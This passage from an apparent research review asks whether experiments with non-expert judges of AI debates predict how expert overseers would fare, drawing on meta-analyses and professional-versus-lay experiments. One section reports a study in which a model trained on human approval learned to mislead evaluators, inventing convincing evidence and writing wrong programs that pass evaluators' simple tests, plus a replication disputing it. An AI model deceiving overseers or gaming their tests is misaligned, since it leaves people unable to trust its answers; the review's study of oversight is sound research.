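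The estimate for familiarity with the bias is also less precise than it looks. If the odds ratio refers to one point on the seven-point scale, as it does for Liu and colleagues' confidence ratings, the interval for the whole scale runs from about 0.43 to 2.2. Someone at the top of the scale could then have anywhere from less than half to more than double the odds of following the rhetoric that someone at the bottom has. Solving detective puzzles is also not a profession, and Liu and colleagues did not recruit people by profession, so their results don't show whether a forensic scientist would see through empty forensic jargon that impresses everyone else.

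### Models trained on human approval

Liu and colleagues told their models which rhetoric to use. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to mislead people from ordinary training, without being told to. After the training, people accepted more of the model's wrong answers. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about stories and had three minutes for each. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each.

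The trained model's wrong answers had fewer obvious warning signs. It invented more convincing evidence and was less likely to switch from defending one answer to defending the other. Its wrong programs were also harder to read. Some passed all three to five of the tests that a student wrote, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test.

The training reward partly explains this. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model therefore learned to pass the kind of tests these evaluators tended to write, and a professional tester who wrote different ones might have caught more of the bad programs. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare more and less capable evaluators.

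Later work has cast doubt on the training itself. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scores answers during training, was not given the story, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The code also cut off part of the description for about 30% of the programming problems.

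When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at around 50% in the original setup. They reran only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead. The original experiment still shows that people under time pressure accept more wrong answers when those answers are more polished, but it is no longer good evidence that standard training produces such answers.

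### Does knowledge protect a judge?

Experts start with fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to abandon. An expert who is right 90% of the time before a debate and corrects 35% of their wrong answers will become more accurate only if they abandon fewer than 4% of their right ones. The non-experts in the experiment on technical topics abandoned 11%. The table shows the change in this expert's accuracy under three assumptions. The first row uses the non-experts' rates, and the figures in the other two are invented.

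| Assumption about the expert | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to arguments as non-experts do | 35% | 11% | −6.4 points |
| Knowledge helps the expert tell good arguments from bad | 50% | 2% | +3.2 points |
| The expert rarely changes their mind | 5% | 1% | −0.4 points |

Knowledge should help judges, because experts can check a claim against what they know and are more likely to see that a reported flaw is real. They may also know which evidence deserves attention. In one of Liu and colleagues' stories, about a stolen necklace, judges who based their verdicts on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, while the others were right in only 4 of 16. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63% compared with 76%), so judges need to know when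 that evidence matters.

On the other hand, experts may have stronger beliefs to defend. In the experiment on COVID-19 claims, judges who were very confident before a debate corrected 33% of their wrong answers afterwards, while those who started with low confidence corrected 62%. The very confident judges were no better at keeping their right answers, abandoning 13% of them compared with 12% for the low-confidence group. This is limited evidence about experts, because the low-confidence figures come from only about 30 sessions and a confident non-expert may not know very much. Still, anchoring also affects trained court judges, so professional knowledge does not rule out ordinary biases.

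If experts rarely change their minds, a debate would do little to harm or improve their judgments. A laboratory would pay for two sets of arguments and get almost the same verdicts the experts would have given alone. The lack of benefit would be hardest to notice when most of the experts' initial answers were right, because their accuracy would be high whether or not the debate had corrected any mistakes.

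We cannot use results from non-experts to predict how firmly experts hold on to right answers, because many of the non-experts' right answers were probably guesses. Before the debates, the 92 people who judged debates about technical topics had only 38 right answers between them, fewer than expected from tossing coins. Unlike someone who guessed correctly, a lawyer who knows why a clause is invalid has a reason to reject a clever argument that it is valid.

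## Meta-analyses comparing students, the public and elites

None of the oversight experiments described so far put experts and non-experts through the same protocol, but researchers in psychology, law and political science have often run the same study on two kinds of people. Meta-analyses, which combine many studies, can estimate how much the choice of participants affected the results. The tasks in these fields differ from AI oversight in many ways, so the averages only suggest what to expect from a protocol that nobody has tried on experts.

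### Average responses and treatment effects

Two groups can differ in their average responses, in how a treatment affects them, or in both. Only a difference in the treatment's effect, which statisticians call an interaction, matters for whether a protocol that helps one group will help the other as much. Students and lawyers, for example, can start at very different levels and still gain equally from the same protocol.

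Mock jurors read or watch an account of a trial and give a verdict as if they were on the jury. Research on them mostly concerns average responses. Bornstein's *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* found that most of these studies used students and presented the trial in writing. Bornstein, Golding and colleagues (2017) later combined 53 studies with 17,716 participants, mainly to compare students' verdicts with those of other adults. The two groups gave guilty verdicts about equally often and awarded similar damages.

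That suggests students can stand in for other adults when researchers estimate how often a jury would convict. But an oversight protocol is more like an extra witness, so a more useful comparison would test whether adding a witness changes students' verdicts as much as other people's. The other adults were also lay people, as real jurors are, so the existing comparison doesn't include professional judges.

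Students and other adults can give different average answers and still respond alike to a treatment. *In Defense of External Validity* (Snook, 2011) found a few small differences in average responses across several studies, but never an interaction between group and treatment. For *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) gave the same paid survey to almost all the undergraduates at one university, a representative sample of Americans and workers on Mechanical Turk. The correlations between behaviours were similar in all three groups, although non-students' answers contained more noise.

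However, a study that can comfortably detect an effect may have little chance of detecting an interaction, meaning a difference in that effect between groups. If a researcher divides participants equally between two groups and two conditions, the standard error of the difference between the groups' effects is twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

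### Students and other adults

Peterson (2001), in *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research*, used 30 meta-analyses to compare college students with other adults on 65 behavioural or psychological relationships, with data from more than 350,000 people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Random is That?*, the relationship ran in opposite directions for students and non-students in nearly one case in five, and in another 29% of cases the larger effect was at least twice the smaller one.

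Peterson found that these differences went either way, with no systematic pattern, so researchers cannot correct for them by scaling student effects up or down. Peterson concluded that researchers should repeat student studies on non-students before generalising from them.

These figures probably overstate how much the type of participant matters. A meta-analysis usually takes its student and adult results from different studies, which may also have used different materials and measures. Chance also contributes, especially when effects are small. Correlations of .02 and .04 differ by a factor of two, but the gap between them is only a fifteenth of the gap between .50 and .80, which differ by a factor of 1.6. Peterson recommended, at a minimum, repeating a study with students from a different university, so he evidently did not assume that even two groups of students would agree.

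Students' answers were also slightly more alike than other adults' in four further meta-analyses that Peterson examined. Researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, so this can make the standardised effect larger for students even if the treatment moved both groups by the same amount.

### From the laboratory to the field

Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, made a larger comparison of psychological effects in the laboratory with the same effects in more realistic settings. He searched more than 1,100 papers and found 82 meta-analyses with 217 such pairs. He expressed every effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 when there is no effect and 1 or −1 when the relationship is perfect. By the usual rule of thumb, .1 is small, .3 medium and .5 large.

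Excluding one outlier pair, laboratory and field effects correlated at .71, close to the .73 that Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman had found for 38 pairs in 1999. Effects that were larger in the laboratory therefore tended to be larger in the field, but individual effects could still change a good deal. The difference between the two settings averaged only .01, but its standard deviation was .18, slightly more than the average effect in either setting (.17). Thirty of 215 effects (14%) changed sign.

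Large effects survived the move much better than small ones:

| Effect in the laboratory | Number of pairs | Correlation with the field effect | Changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 112 | .47 | 22.7% |
| Medium | 66 | .56 | 6.1% |
| Large | 38 | .83 | 2.6% |

A simple calculation explains most of the pattern in the last column. Suppose every effect shifts by a random amount when it is measured in the field, with the standard deviation of .18 that Mitchell found. An effect of .1 would then change sign about 29% of the time, an effect of .3 about 5% of the time and an effect of .5 less than 1% of the time. Large effects would change sign less often even if they shift as much as small ones, because they start further from zero.

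The correlation between laboratory and field effects differed considerably across subfields of psychology. In industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, it was .89, and only two of 71 effects changed sign between the laboratory and the field. In social psychology it was .53, and 21 of 80 changed sign. Social psychologists had studied more small effects, but this explains only part of the difference, because among small effects alone the correlation was .53 for industrial and organisational psychology and .30 for social psychology.

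Mitchell suggests another explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Psychologists who study work often try to bring the real task into the laboratory, whereas social psychologists more often use different materials to evoke the right thoughts or feelings. Sandwiching experiments on medical or legal questions resemble the first approach. A debate about a science fiction story hidden from the judge is closer to the second, because the judge has to depend on the debaters, as a real overseer might, but the material isn't taken from a real job.

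A subfield with a high average can still include topics for which laboratory studies predict field results poorly. Laboratory studies of performance evaluation, in which people rate others' work, predicted field results less well than studies of other workplace topics did. Performance evaluation is probably the topic in Mitchell's data most similar to oversight. Mitchell warns that each topic's figure rests on few comparisons, so extreme values can easily distort it.

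Mitchell's results cannot isolate the effect of who took part. Coppock and Green (2015) point out that laboratory and field studies typically differ in participants, context, treatment and measurement all at once. A student who judges one debate for course credit and a lawyer who grades a model's answers at work would also differ in all four ways. Mitchell's spread may therefore be a fair guide to how much results would change between an oversight experiment and professional use, but it probably exaggerates the effect of replacing students with lawyers alone.

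### Political elites and the public

Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, came much closer to isolating the type of participant. He collected paired experiments, in which researchers randomly assigned the same treatments to political elites and to a sample of the public or another convenient group. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people. Kertzer found 26 studies with 162 treatments, and calculated the interaction for each one:

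difference = effect on elites − effect on the public

Of the 162 differences, 39 (24%) were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If elites and the public never really differed, about eight would still be expected to be significant by chance. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no greater than 0.05 × k/162, and counts the first k differences as significant. Nineteen differences (12%) passed, so the cut-off was a p-value of about .006.

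Kertzer concluded that elites and the public responded with similar strength 88% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the public as a proxy for professionals, but it counts every difference that was not statistically significant as a similarity. The 88% also reflects a statistical correction that reduces false positives but makes real differences easier to miss. Missing a real difference is the greater risk for a laboratory that relies on a proxy, so the 24% of comparisons that differed significantly before the correction also matter.

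Elite samples also tend to be small, because senior officials are hard to recruit. Suppose an experiment on a yes-or-no decision has 1,000 members of the public and 100 elites, with each group split evenly between two conditions. If opinion is about evenly divided, the treatment effects in the two groups must differ by about 21 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 10 points, which would be large for an oversight protocol, the experiment would detect it only about 16% of the time.

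Kertzer also compared elite and public opinion, using 1,504 matched questions on foreign policy that 26,220 people answered between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two ranged from .38 to .80, depending on the year, and from .76 to .90 after he adjusted for demographic characteristics. Much of the apparent gap therefore came from characteristics such as age and education. But this result concerns average responses, and reweighting cannot account for professional knowledge that nobody in the public sample has.

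### When neither group responds

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, examined each of the 162 treatments and excluded 23, including some that the original researchers never expected to work. For instance, one study had tested whether newspaper opinion articles changed readers' minds about subjects the articles did not discuss. Guntermann and Lenz then pooled similar treatments within each study, which left 90 effects and made many of the estimates more precise.

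| Effects compared | Differed after correction |
|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| After exclusions | 16 of 139 (12%) |
| After exclusions and pooling | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Where the study checked that the treatment had registered | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Where the effect on the public was significant | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Where the effect on elites was significant | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Where both effects were significant | 63% |
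| Where neither effect was significant | 7% |

Guntermann and Lenz accept that Kertzer's broad result survives the exclusions and pooling. They are more worried that so few of the treatments had any detectable effect. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites. When neither group responded to a treatment, its effects on the two groups were bound to look similar.

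Null results in both groups can have several explanations. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, participants may have skimmed past it, as survey respondents often do, or it may have affected only one group in a study too small to detect the difference. Guntermann and Lenz cite one estimate that average statistical power in political science, the chance of detecting a real effect, is about 11%. Only the first explanation makes the groups alike, and even then the results don't show whether they would respond alike to a treatment that works.

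The same problem could arise with oversight protocols. Suppose researchers repeated Parrish and colleagues' debates with lawyers, and the lawyers gained as little from reading the arguments as the crowdworkers had. Both effects would be near zero, which might mean that debate helps neither group, or that nobody read the arguments carefully. The result would not be evidence that crowdworkers are a good proxy for lawyers when debate does help.

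A related pattern appeared in the Many Labs project, in which teams at many sites repeated the same psychology experiments. Yarkoni (2013), in *what we can and can't learn from the many labs replication project*, observes that results near zero were remarkably consistent between sites, while larger effects varied more. Consistency across samples is therefore easiest to find for treatments that have little or no effect.

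### Selecting the treatments that worked

Looking only at significant effects exaggerates the differences between groups. The earlier experiment with 1,000 members of the public and 100 elites illustrates this if we assume that the treatment raises support by exactly 10 points in both groups. The elite sample is so small that its estimate is significant only when it happens to reach about 20 points. This occurs in about 17% of such experiments, where the estimated effect on elites averages about 25 points. Elites then appear much more responsive than the public, even though the true effects are equal.

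In this example, the difference between the groups would be significant in about 16% of the experiments with a significant elite effect, compared with 5% of all the experiments. If the treatment had no effect on either group, about 70% of the few elite effects that reached significance by chance would differ significantly from the public's. Selecting experiments with significant elite effects could therefore explain much of Guntermann and Lenz's figure of 19 out of 30.

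Luck is unlikely to account for all of it. If none of the 90 treatments had worked on elites, chance would have produced four or five significant effects instead of 30. Selecting on the public's results also causes much less distortion when the public sample is large. In the example, the rate of significant differences would stay near 5% if the treatment worked equally well in both groups and rise to about 10% if it had no effect on either, compared with the 43% that Guntermann and Lenz found.

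Those 12 differences out of 28 are also the most relevant result for oversight, because a laboratory considering a protocol that helped non-experts would want to know how often experts respond differently to a treatment that works on other people. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around this 43% rate runs from roughly 27% to 61%, and the real uncertainty is greater because some of the effects come from the same study. A significant difference may be in size alone, so these results do not show that the effect reversed in 43% of cases. In the other 16 cases, some of the elite samples may have been too small to reveal a difference.

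Guntermann and Lenz also noticed that many of the treatments tested psychological biases that researchers already knew affected both groups. Without these treatments, the share that differed rose from 23% to 30%. A protocol that works by countering a common bias might therefore carry over from non-experts to experts more reliably than one that works by supplying knowledge.

### Paired experiments with stronger treatments

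Between November 2022 and January 2023, Peez, in *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, asked 253 US executive staffers and 1,004 members of the public whether they supported increasing US sanctions against Russia. Peez first told some of them that, according to polls, 80% of the public did. Without this information, 68.0% of the staffers and 54.8% of the public were in favour. The information clearly affected the public, raising support by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points among staffers.

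The poll's effect on staffers was about half its effect on the public, and part of the gap may arise because a larger share of staffers already supported more sanctions. Among people who would not otherwise have supported more sanctions, the poll's effect was equivalent to persuading 26% of staffers and 35% of the public. The gaps also shrank when Peez compared staffers with similar members of the public.

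The experiment also shows that even a fairly large elite sample can give an imprecise estimate. If half of each group saw the poll, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.3-point difference runs from about −5 to +20 points, so staffers may have responded slightly more than the public or hardly at all. A meta-analysis that counted significant differences would classify the two groups as similar.

*Elitism versus Populism* (Bram, 2025) offers better evidence of similarity, because politicians and the public both responded to the treatment. Bram ran five experiments with about 300 state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public in the United States. In three of them, he varied whether the participant's own party held the majority, then asked about policies that would weaken the other party. Politicians and the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's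 power. On abstract questions about minority rights, however, politicians gave more principled answers than the public did.

The politicians therefore differed from the public in their average answers to abstract questions but resembled the public when their party stood to gain. Professional experience did not remove the motive to favor their own party. This suggests non-experts may be good proxies where a protocol depends on a motive that professionals share, such as wanting to be proved right. It is weaker evidence that they are good proxies for experts at spotting a false legal claim, since party loyalty requires no special knowledge.

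Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, looked at why different samples so often give the same result. They compared 27 survey experiments with replications on other samples (101,745 responses in total) and estimated the effects separately for different kinds of people. In most cases the effects were similar across these subgroups. If a treatment affects everyone in much the same way, the choice of participants makes little difference to the result. *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* corrected some labels and references but changed none of the estimates.

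Whether this applies to oversight depends on how much a protocol's effects vary with the overseer's knowledge. Most survey experiments show people a message or change the wording of a question, and everyone can understand the materials. But a debate about a contract may affect someone who can recognise a bad precedent very differently from someone who cannot. Effects already vary in the experiments with language models, where the same debates helped some model judges and harmed others.

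### A prior for a new protocol

Before anyone tests a protocol on experts, these results can supply a prior for how the experts will perform. The size of the non-experts' gain matters most for predicting whether experts would gain too. When accuracy is near 50%, a gain of 12 percentage points corresponds to an effect of about r = .12, which is small by Mitchell's standard. Nearly a quarter of the small effects in his data changed sign.

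By the same measure, some results from Khan and colleagues' debates about stories that judges could not read would be more likely to carry over to experts than others. Debate's 28-point advantage over answering unaided is a medium-sized effect (r ≈ .32), and only 6% of medium effects changed sign. Its 10-point advantage over consultancy is small (r ≈ .13). A laboratory could be fairly confident that experts who could not read the source would also benefit from seeing a debate, but much less confident that they would do better with debate than with consultancy.

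A simple prior for the size of the experts' gain is centred on the non-experts' gain, with Mitchell's standard deviation of .18. If students gained 12 points, the best guess for lawyers would also be 12 points, with a standard deviation of 18 points and about a one-in-four chance that the protocol made them less accurate. If the lawyers already scored 90%, they could gain at most 10 points, so small gains and losses would be more likely.

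This spread could be too wide, because laboratory and field studies differ in more than their participants. Kertzer's paired experiments avoid that problem, and most of the differences he measured were too small or too uncertain to be significant. The spread could also be too narrow, because Mitchell compared averages over many studies, which are more reliable than the result of a single oversight experiment, and because none of these meta-analyses isolates a gap in the professional skill that a protocol is meant to supplement. Vaccaro and colleagues found equal averages for experts and non-experts working with AI, but this does not settle the question either, since the two groups were mostly in different experiments.

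Such a prior carries little weight once researchers have any results from experts. If lawyers are right about 80% of the time and their verdicts are independent, a prior with a standard deviation of 18 points is as informative as a trial with about 20 verdicts, half of them with the protocol. If the true spread is half as wide, the prior is as informative as about 80 verdicts, which a few lawyers could produce in a day or two.

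## Professionals and lay people given the same task

Pooled results show how often professionals and lay people respond differently to a treatment, but a laboratory choosing an oversight protocol also needs to know when to expect a difference. Researchers in law, finance and software engineering have given professionals the same tasks as students or the public, without any AI. Their results suggest three possible explanations:

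- Practice: expertise changes the result when the task resembles what professionals do every day.
- Levels: expertise changes how well people perform, but not so much how they respond to a treatment.
- Habits: professionals bring habits from work that misfire in an artificial task.

If the levels explanation is right, experiments on students can show how much a protocol would help lawyers on any task. If the practice explanation is right, they can show this only for tasks that are unfamiliar to lawyers. If the habits explanation is right, even an experiment on lawyers could misrepresent how they perform at work.

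### Judges who set their politics aside

Some researchers have used experiments on the public and on law students as evidence that judges decide cases politically. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues objected in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016) that legal training might protect judges from this bias. They tested 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public on two invented cases.

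In one case, participants decided whether a group that had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve had broken a law against leaving debris there. Some participants read that the group was helping immigrants, and others that its members were construction workers. In the other, a police officer had warned a family-counselling centre that a job applicant was secretly an activist from the opposite side of the abortion debate. The centre was either pro-life or pro-choice, and participants decided whether the officer had broken the law if he did not know the disclosure was illegal. Both laws were ambiguous, but the politics of the people involved were legally irrelevant.

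The politics of the case affected the public's judgments. Among people with hierarchical and individualist values, 77% found a violation when the containers belonged to the immigrant-aid group and 41% when they belonged to the construction workers. Among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, the figures were 52% and 74%. Across both cases, Kahan and colleagues estimated that changing the politics shifted a member of the public's chance of finding a violation by 22 percentage points (plus or minus 6) in the direction that suited their values.

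The estimate for judges was −5 points (plus or minus 12), so they may have had a small bias, but it was probably much smaller than the public's. The two groups differed by 27 points (plus or minus 14). Lawyers' verdicts showed no political pattern either, which suggests that the protection against bias doesn't come only from experience as a judge.

The judges did disagree about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, along the same political lines as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that professional judgment protects people from political bias only within their own field. In their account, experienced lawyers recognise a type of case much as strong chess players recognise a position, and attend to the facts that matter for it.

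Law students were much closer to the public than the lawyers were. Among participants with the most relevant values, changing the centre's politics in the police case moved students' verdicts by a raw average of 18 points in the direction that suited their values, compared with 11 points for the public. A laboratory might well recruit law students as a cheap substitute for lawyers, but in this experiment the students showed a bias that the lawyers did not. The students had all chosen law and completed at least one semester, so their difference from the lawyers probably owes more to training and experience than to the kind of person who studies law. Age, or a difference in who volunteered, could also have contributed.

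### Numbers that still sway judges

Legal experience does not remove anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number the person has just seen. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges on anchoring and four other common errors of judgment. The judges seemed somewhat less susceptible than lay people to two of the five. According to the legal news site Above the Law, judges given the anchoring problem awarded an average of $1.25 million in damages without an anchor and $882,000 with one, or 29% less.

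Later studies have repeatedly found the same effect. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports experiments on more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, and awarded more compensation when they knew about a legal cap on damages. *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) found that even a street address influenced the numbers that 563 judges chose.

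Studies that test only judges can show that professionals have a bias, but not whether it is weaker than other people's. Their results still don't fit the practice explanation well, because trial judges set sentences and damages as part of their job. Rachlinski and colleagues argue that people construct numerical judgments anew in each case instead of using a fixed mental scale. If so, a judge can spend years awarding damages without developing a reliable sense of what a particular injury is worth.

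### Traders who reacted more than students

Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, expected professional experience to weaken myopic loss aversion, but found that it was associated with a stronger bias. People with this bias weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size and judge an investment by its latest result instead of its long-run return. If they check an investment often, they will see more losses and may give up on a good bet.

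The participants were 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 undergraduates. In each of nine rounds, they received 100 units and chose how many to bet. They had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times the bet and otherwise lost it, so each unit bet gained a sixth of a unit on average. In one condition, people learned the result after every round. In the other, they set the same bet for three rounds at a time and learned only the combined result.

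Someone who feels losses 1.4 times as strongly as gains would prefer not to bet if they judged each round separately, because a one-unit bet would have a value of (1/3 × 2.5) − (1.4 × 2/3) = −0.10. If they saw only the total over three rounds, wins would offset some of the losses, and betting one unit in each round would have a value of +0.14. Less frequent feedback should therefore make this person bet more, although the odds are the same.

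Students bet an average of 51 units with frequent feedback and 62.5 with infrequent feedback. Traders bet 45 and about 75. Infrequent feedback therefore raised the average bet by about 12 units for students and 30 for traders. When participants later bet their own winnings, traders staked about 60% of their money with infrequent feedback and less than 40% with frequent feedback.

The student results correctly predicted the direction of the effect on traders but greatly underestimated its size. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that people who watch their gains and losses all day carry the habit into a simple lottery. The trader group also included clerks and other exchange staff, although Haigh and List found no significant differences between the types of floor worker.

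### Traders who trusted the crowd less

In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) returned to the same exchange to study how people use other people's judgments. They tested 55 market professionals and 54 students, in groups of five or six. In each round, the experimenter rolled a die to choose one of two urns. In the simpler version of the game, urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. Participants took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing which urn they thought it came from. They heard the earlier participants' guesses but did not see their draws.

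If the first two people say A, the third should say A even after drawing a *b*, because their guesses suggest that both drew an *a*. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine such evidence, the probability of urn A is then two-thirds. The next person is in the same position, so the group may settle on an answer without using any more of its members' information. This is called an information cascade, and a group that settles on the wrong urn is in a reverse cascade.

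Students did better than traders by the textbook standard, following Bayes' rule in 81% of their decisions compared with 75% for traders. When the rule required people to ignore their own draw and follow the others, students did so 61% of the time and traders 49%. Yet the two groups earned similar amounts after allowing for the traders' higher stakes.

The textbook standard assumes that everyone who guessed earlier reasoned perfectly. Both groups made mistakes, and traders made more in the early turns. Once Alevy and colleagues allowed for these mistakes, the two-thirds probability in the example fell to 59% for students and 51% for traders, so a trader in that position gave up almost nothing by ignoring the crowd.

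Traders were also more likely to join a cascade if the earlier players had reasoned well in previous rounds, but students were not. In a harder version of the game, where a *b* was much stronger evidence than an *a*, 12% of the traders' cascades were on the wrong urn, compared with 25% of the students'. The traders' rate of joining reverse cascades fell from 13% in the first three rounds to 2% in the last three, while the students' rate did not change significantly.

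Alevy and colleagues also varied whether participants earned money for right answers or lost it for wrong ones. Students followed Bayes' rule about 6 percentage points more often when they stood to lose money, but the prospect of losses made no difference to traders. Professionals from one exchange were unaffected by one treatment related to loss aversion and unusually sensitive to another. We could not have predicted both results from a general claim that experience reduces bias.

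### Students and professionals reading software

Experiments in software engineering are closer to AI oversight because many test ways of finding mistakes. *Empirical Software Engineering Experts on the Use of Students and Professionals* (Falessi, Juristo and colleagues) describes several comparisons with considerably varied results.

Porter and colleagues ran an experiment with students and later repeated it with professionals. Participants inspected software documents for faults in their own way, with a checklist, or with scenarios that told them what kind of fault to look for. Scenarios raised the share of faults found from 35% to 51% among students and from 21% to 38% among professionals. The students' gain of 16 points closely predicted the professionals' gain of 17, even though the professionals found a smaller share of the faults with or without scenarios.

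Other student results would have been poor predictors of how professionals perform. Ciolkowski combined 21 runs of experiments on perspective-based reading, in which each reader takes on a particular role in the project. The method was more effective than checklists or unguided reading for professionals, but had no consistent effect for students. The professionals may have benefited because they held those roles in their jobs, whereas the students had to imagine them.

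Ricca and colleagues found the opposite pattern in four experiments on UML diagrams, a standard way of drawing a program's design. The diagrams helped only people with little experience. A company that relied on results from novices would therefore have rejected a reading method that works for professionals. It would also have given its experienced programmers diagrams that do not help them.

Salman and colleagues compared how professionals and students wrote code with a familiar approach and with a new one. With their usual approach, professionals wrote longer but less complex blocks of code than students did. When both groups tried an approach for the first time, they performed similarly. Most oversight protocols would be new to professionals too, so students might be reasonable proxies for a professional's first session, but they would be less reliable proxies for someone who had used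 the protocol for months.

### A dispute about professionals

Falessi and colleagues also surveyed the beliefs of experimenters in their field. After a discussion among 65 researchers at a 2014 meeting, they wrote 14 statements and sent them to the other attendees. They analysed the answers of 27 people who had each published more than three experiments.

All 27 who gave an opinion agreed that students' suitability as proxies depends on the context and on which developers they represent. Respondents disagreed mostly about the drawbacks of professionals. No more than half of those with an opinion accepted that professionals are less likely than students to follow an assigned method properly, or that experiments on professionals are more likely to underestimate a new technology's benefits.

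Falessi and colleagues claimed from their own experience that students concentrate on finishing the task in the time allowed because they are used to exams. They also claimed that developers who normally choose their own methods tend to adapt the one they are given. After the survey, they still thought professionals often depart from the assigned method, but accepted that there are exceptions.

Feitelson, who reviewed published comparisons of students and professionals in software engineering, considers it counterproductive to single out students. Falessi and colleagues point out that a student with several internships may have more industrial experience than a newly hired professional. The professionals in Alevy and colleagues' experiment also varied. Among the 28 who gave details of their work, those who closed their positions every day were much more likely to join a cascade than those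 who held positions overnight.

### Testing the three explanations

The levels explanation is the easiest to test, because several experiments report both the level and the effect:

| What changed | Measure | Students or public | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers used scenarios | Faults found | 35% → 51% (+16) | 21% → 38% (+17) |
| Simply counting the balls gave the wrong urn | Decisions that followed Bayes' rule | 76% → 49% (−27) | 76% → 42% (−34) |
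| Feedback became less frequent | Units bet | 51 → 62.5 (+12) | 45 → 75 (+30) |
| The politics of the case changed | Shift towards the verdict that suited participants' values | +22 points | −5 points |

Only the experiment on scenarios clearly fits the levels explanation. In the urn game, both groups started from the same level and both did much worse when counting was misleading. In the lottery, traders and students bet almost the same amount on average across the two conditions (60 and 57 units), but the effect on traders was two and a half times as large, which is the reverse of what the levels explanation predicts. The experiments on legal cases, perspective-based reading and diagrams also contradict it, because the treatment worked on one group and had little or no consistent effect on the other.

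Kahan and colleagues provide the best evidence for the practice explanation, since the same judges resisted political bias on legal questions but not on questions about risk. Salman and colleagues' comparison of familiar and unfamiliar approaches also supports it. The anchoring results and the two experiments with traders count against it, since the traders behaved differently from students even though their work doesn't involve drawing balls from urns.

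To test this explanation, researchers would need to rate how closely each task resembles the professionals' job before seeing the data. Almost any task resembles a job in some respect, so they could otherwise find a resemblance to fit any result. For example, the lottery and the urns could be said to resemble trading, because traders take risks and watch what others do. Even with ratings made in advance, knowing that professionals had practised something similar would not let researchers predict whether they would do better or worse than lay people.

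The legal evidence better fits a narrower version, in which practice protects people when it has taught them a shared standard for what matters. Lawyers learn that a litterer's politics are irrelevant, but they may have no comparable standard for converting pain into dollars. This version is based on the same results it explains, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

The habits explanation can account for the traders' stronger reaction to feedback and their reluctance to follow the crowd. It might also explain why professionals sometimes score lower than students, as they did in Porter and colleagues' inspections and in Basili and colleagues' software-testing experiments. However, professionals' habits helped them in the legal cases, which were also artificial, and the traders benefited from attending to how well earlier players had reasoned. In another comparison that Falessi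 and colleagues cite, Remus found that managers made cheaper and less erratic production-scheduling decisions than undergraduates. Researchers can easily blame habit whenever professionals do badly, so the explanation is useful only if they name the habit and predict its effect in advance.

### What oversight tasks resemble

Checking a model's code is most like the experiments on software reading. A critique that points the overseer to a suspicious line works somewhat like a scenario, so how much it helps students could be a fair guide to how much it would help engineers, even if the two groups find very different numbers of bugs. A plain-language explanation of the whole program is more like a diagram and might help only people who can't easily read the code. A protocol that requires the overseer to think like a security tester may work only for people who have done that job, so a disappointing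 result from students would be weak evidence of how experienced testers would do.

Experiments on the public would probably exaggerate how much political loyalties affect a lawyer's verdict in a debate about a statute, where the closest comparison is with the lawyers studied by Kahan and colleagues. They may be a good guide to how the same lawyer would judge a debate about vaccines, where the closest comparison is with the judges who disagreed about climate change. General-purpose models answer questions in many fields, so their overseers could often be judging debates outside their expertise.

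Even within the law, this evidence covers only part of what a debate judge has to do. In Kahan and colleagues' cases, the fact that might sway participants had no legal relevance. A dishonest debater can instead invent a fact that would be highly relevant if it were true, and a lawyer who is excellent at ignoring irrelevant facts may still accept the invented one.

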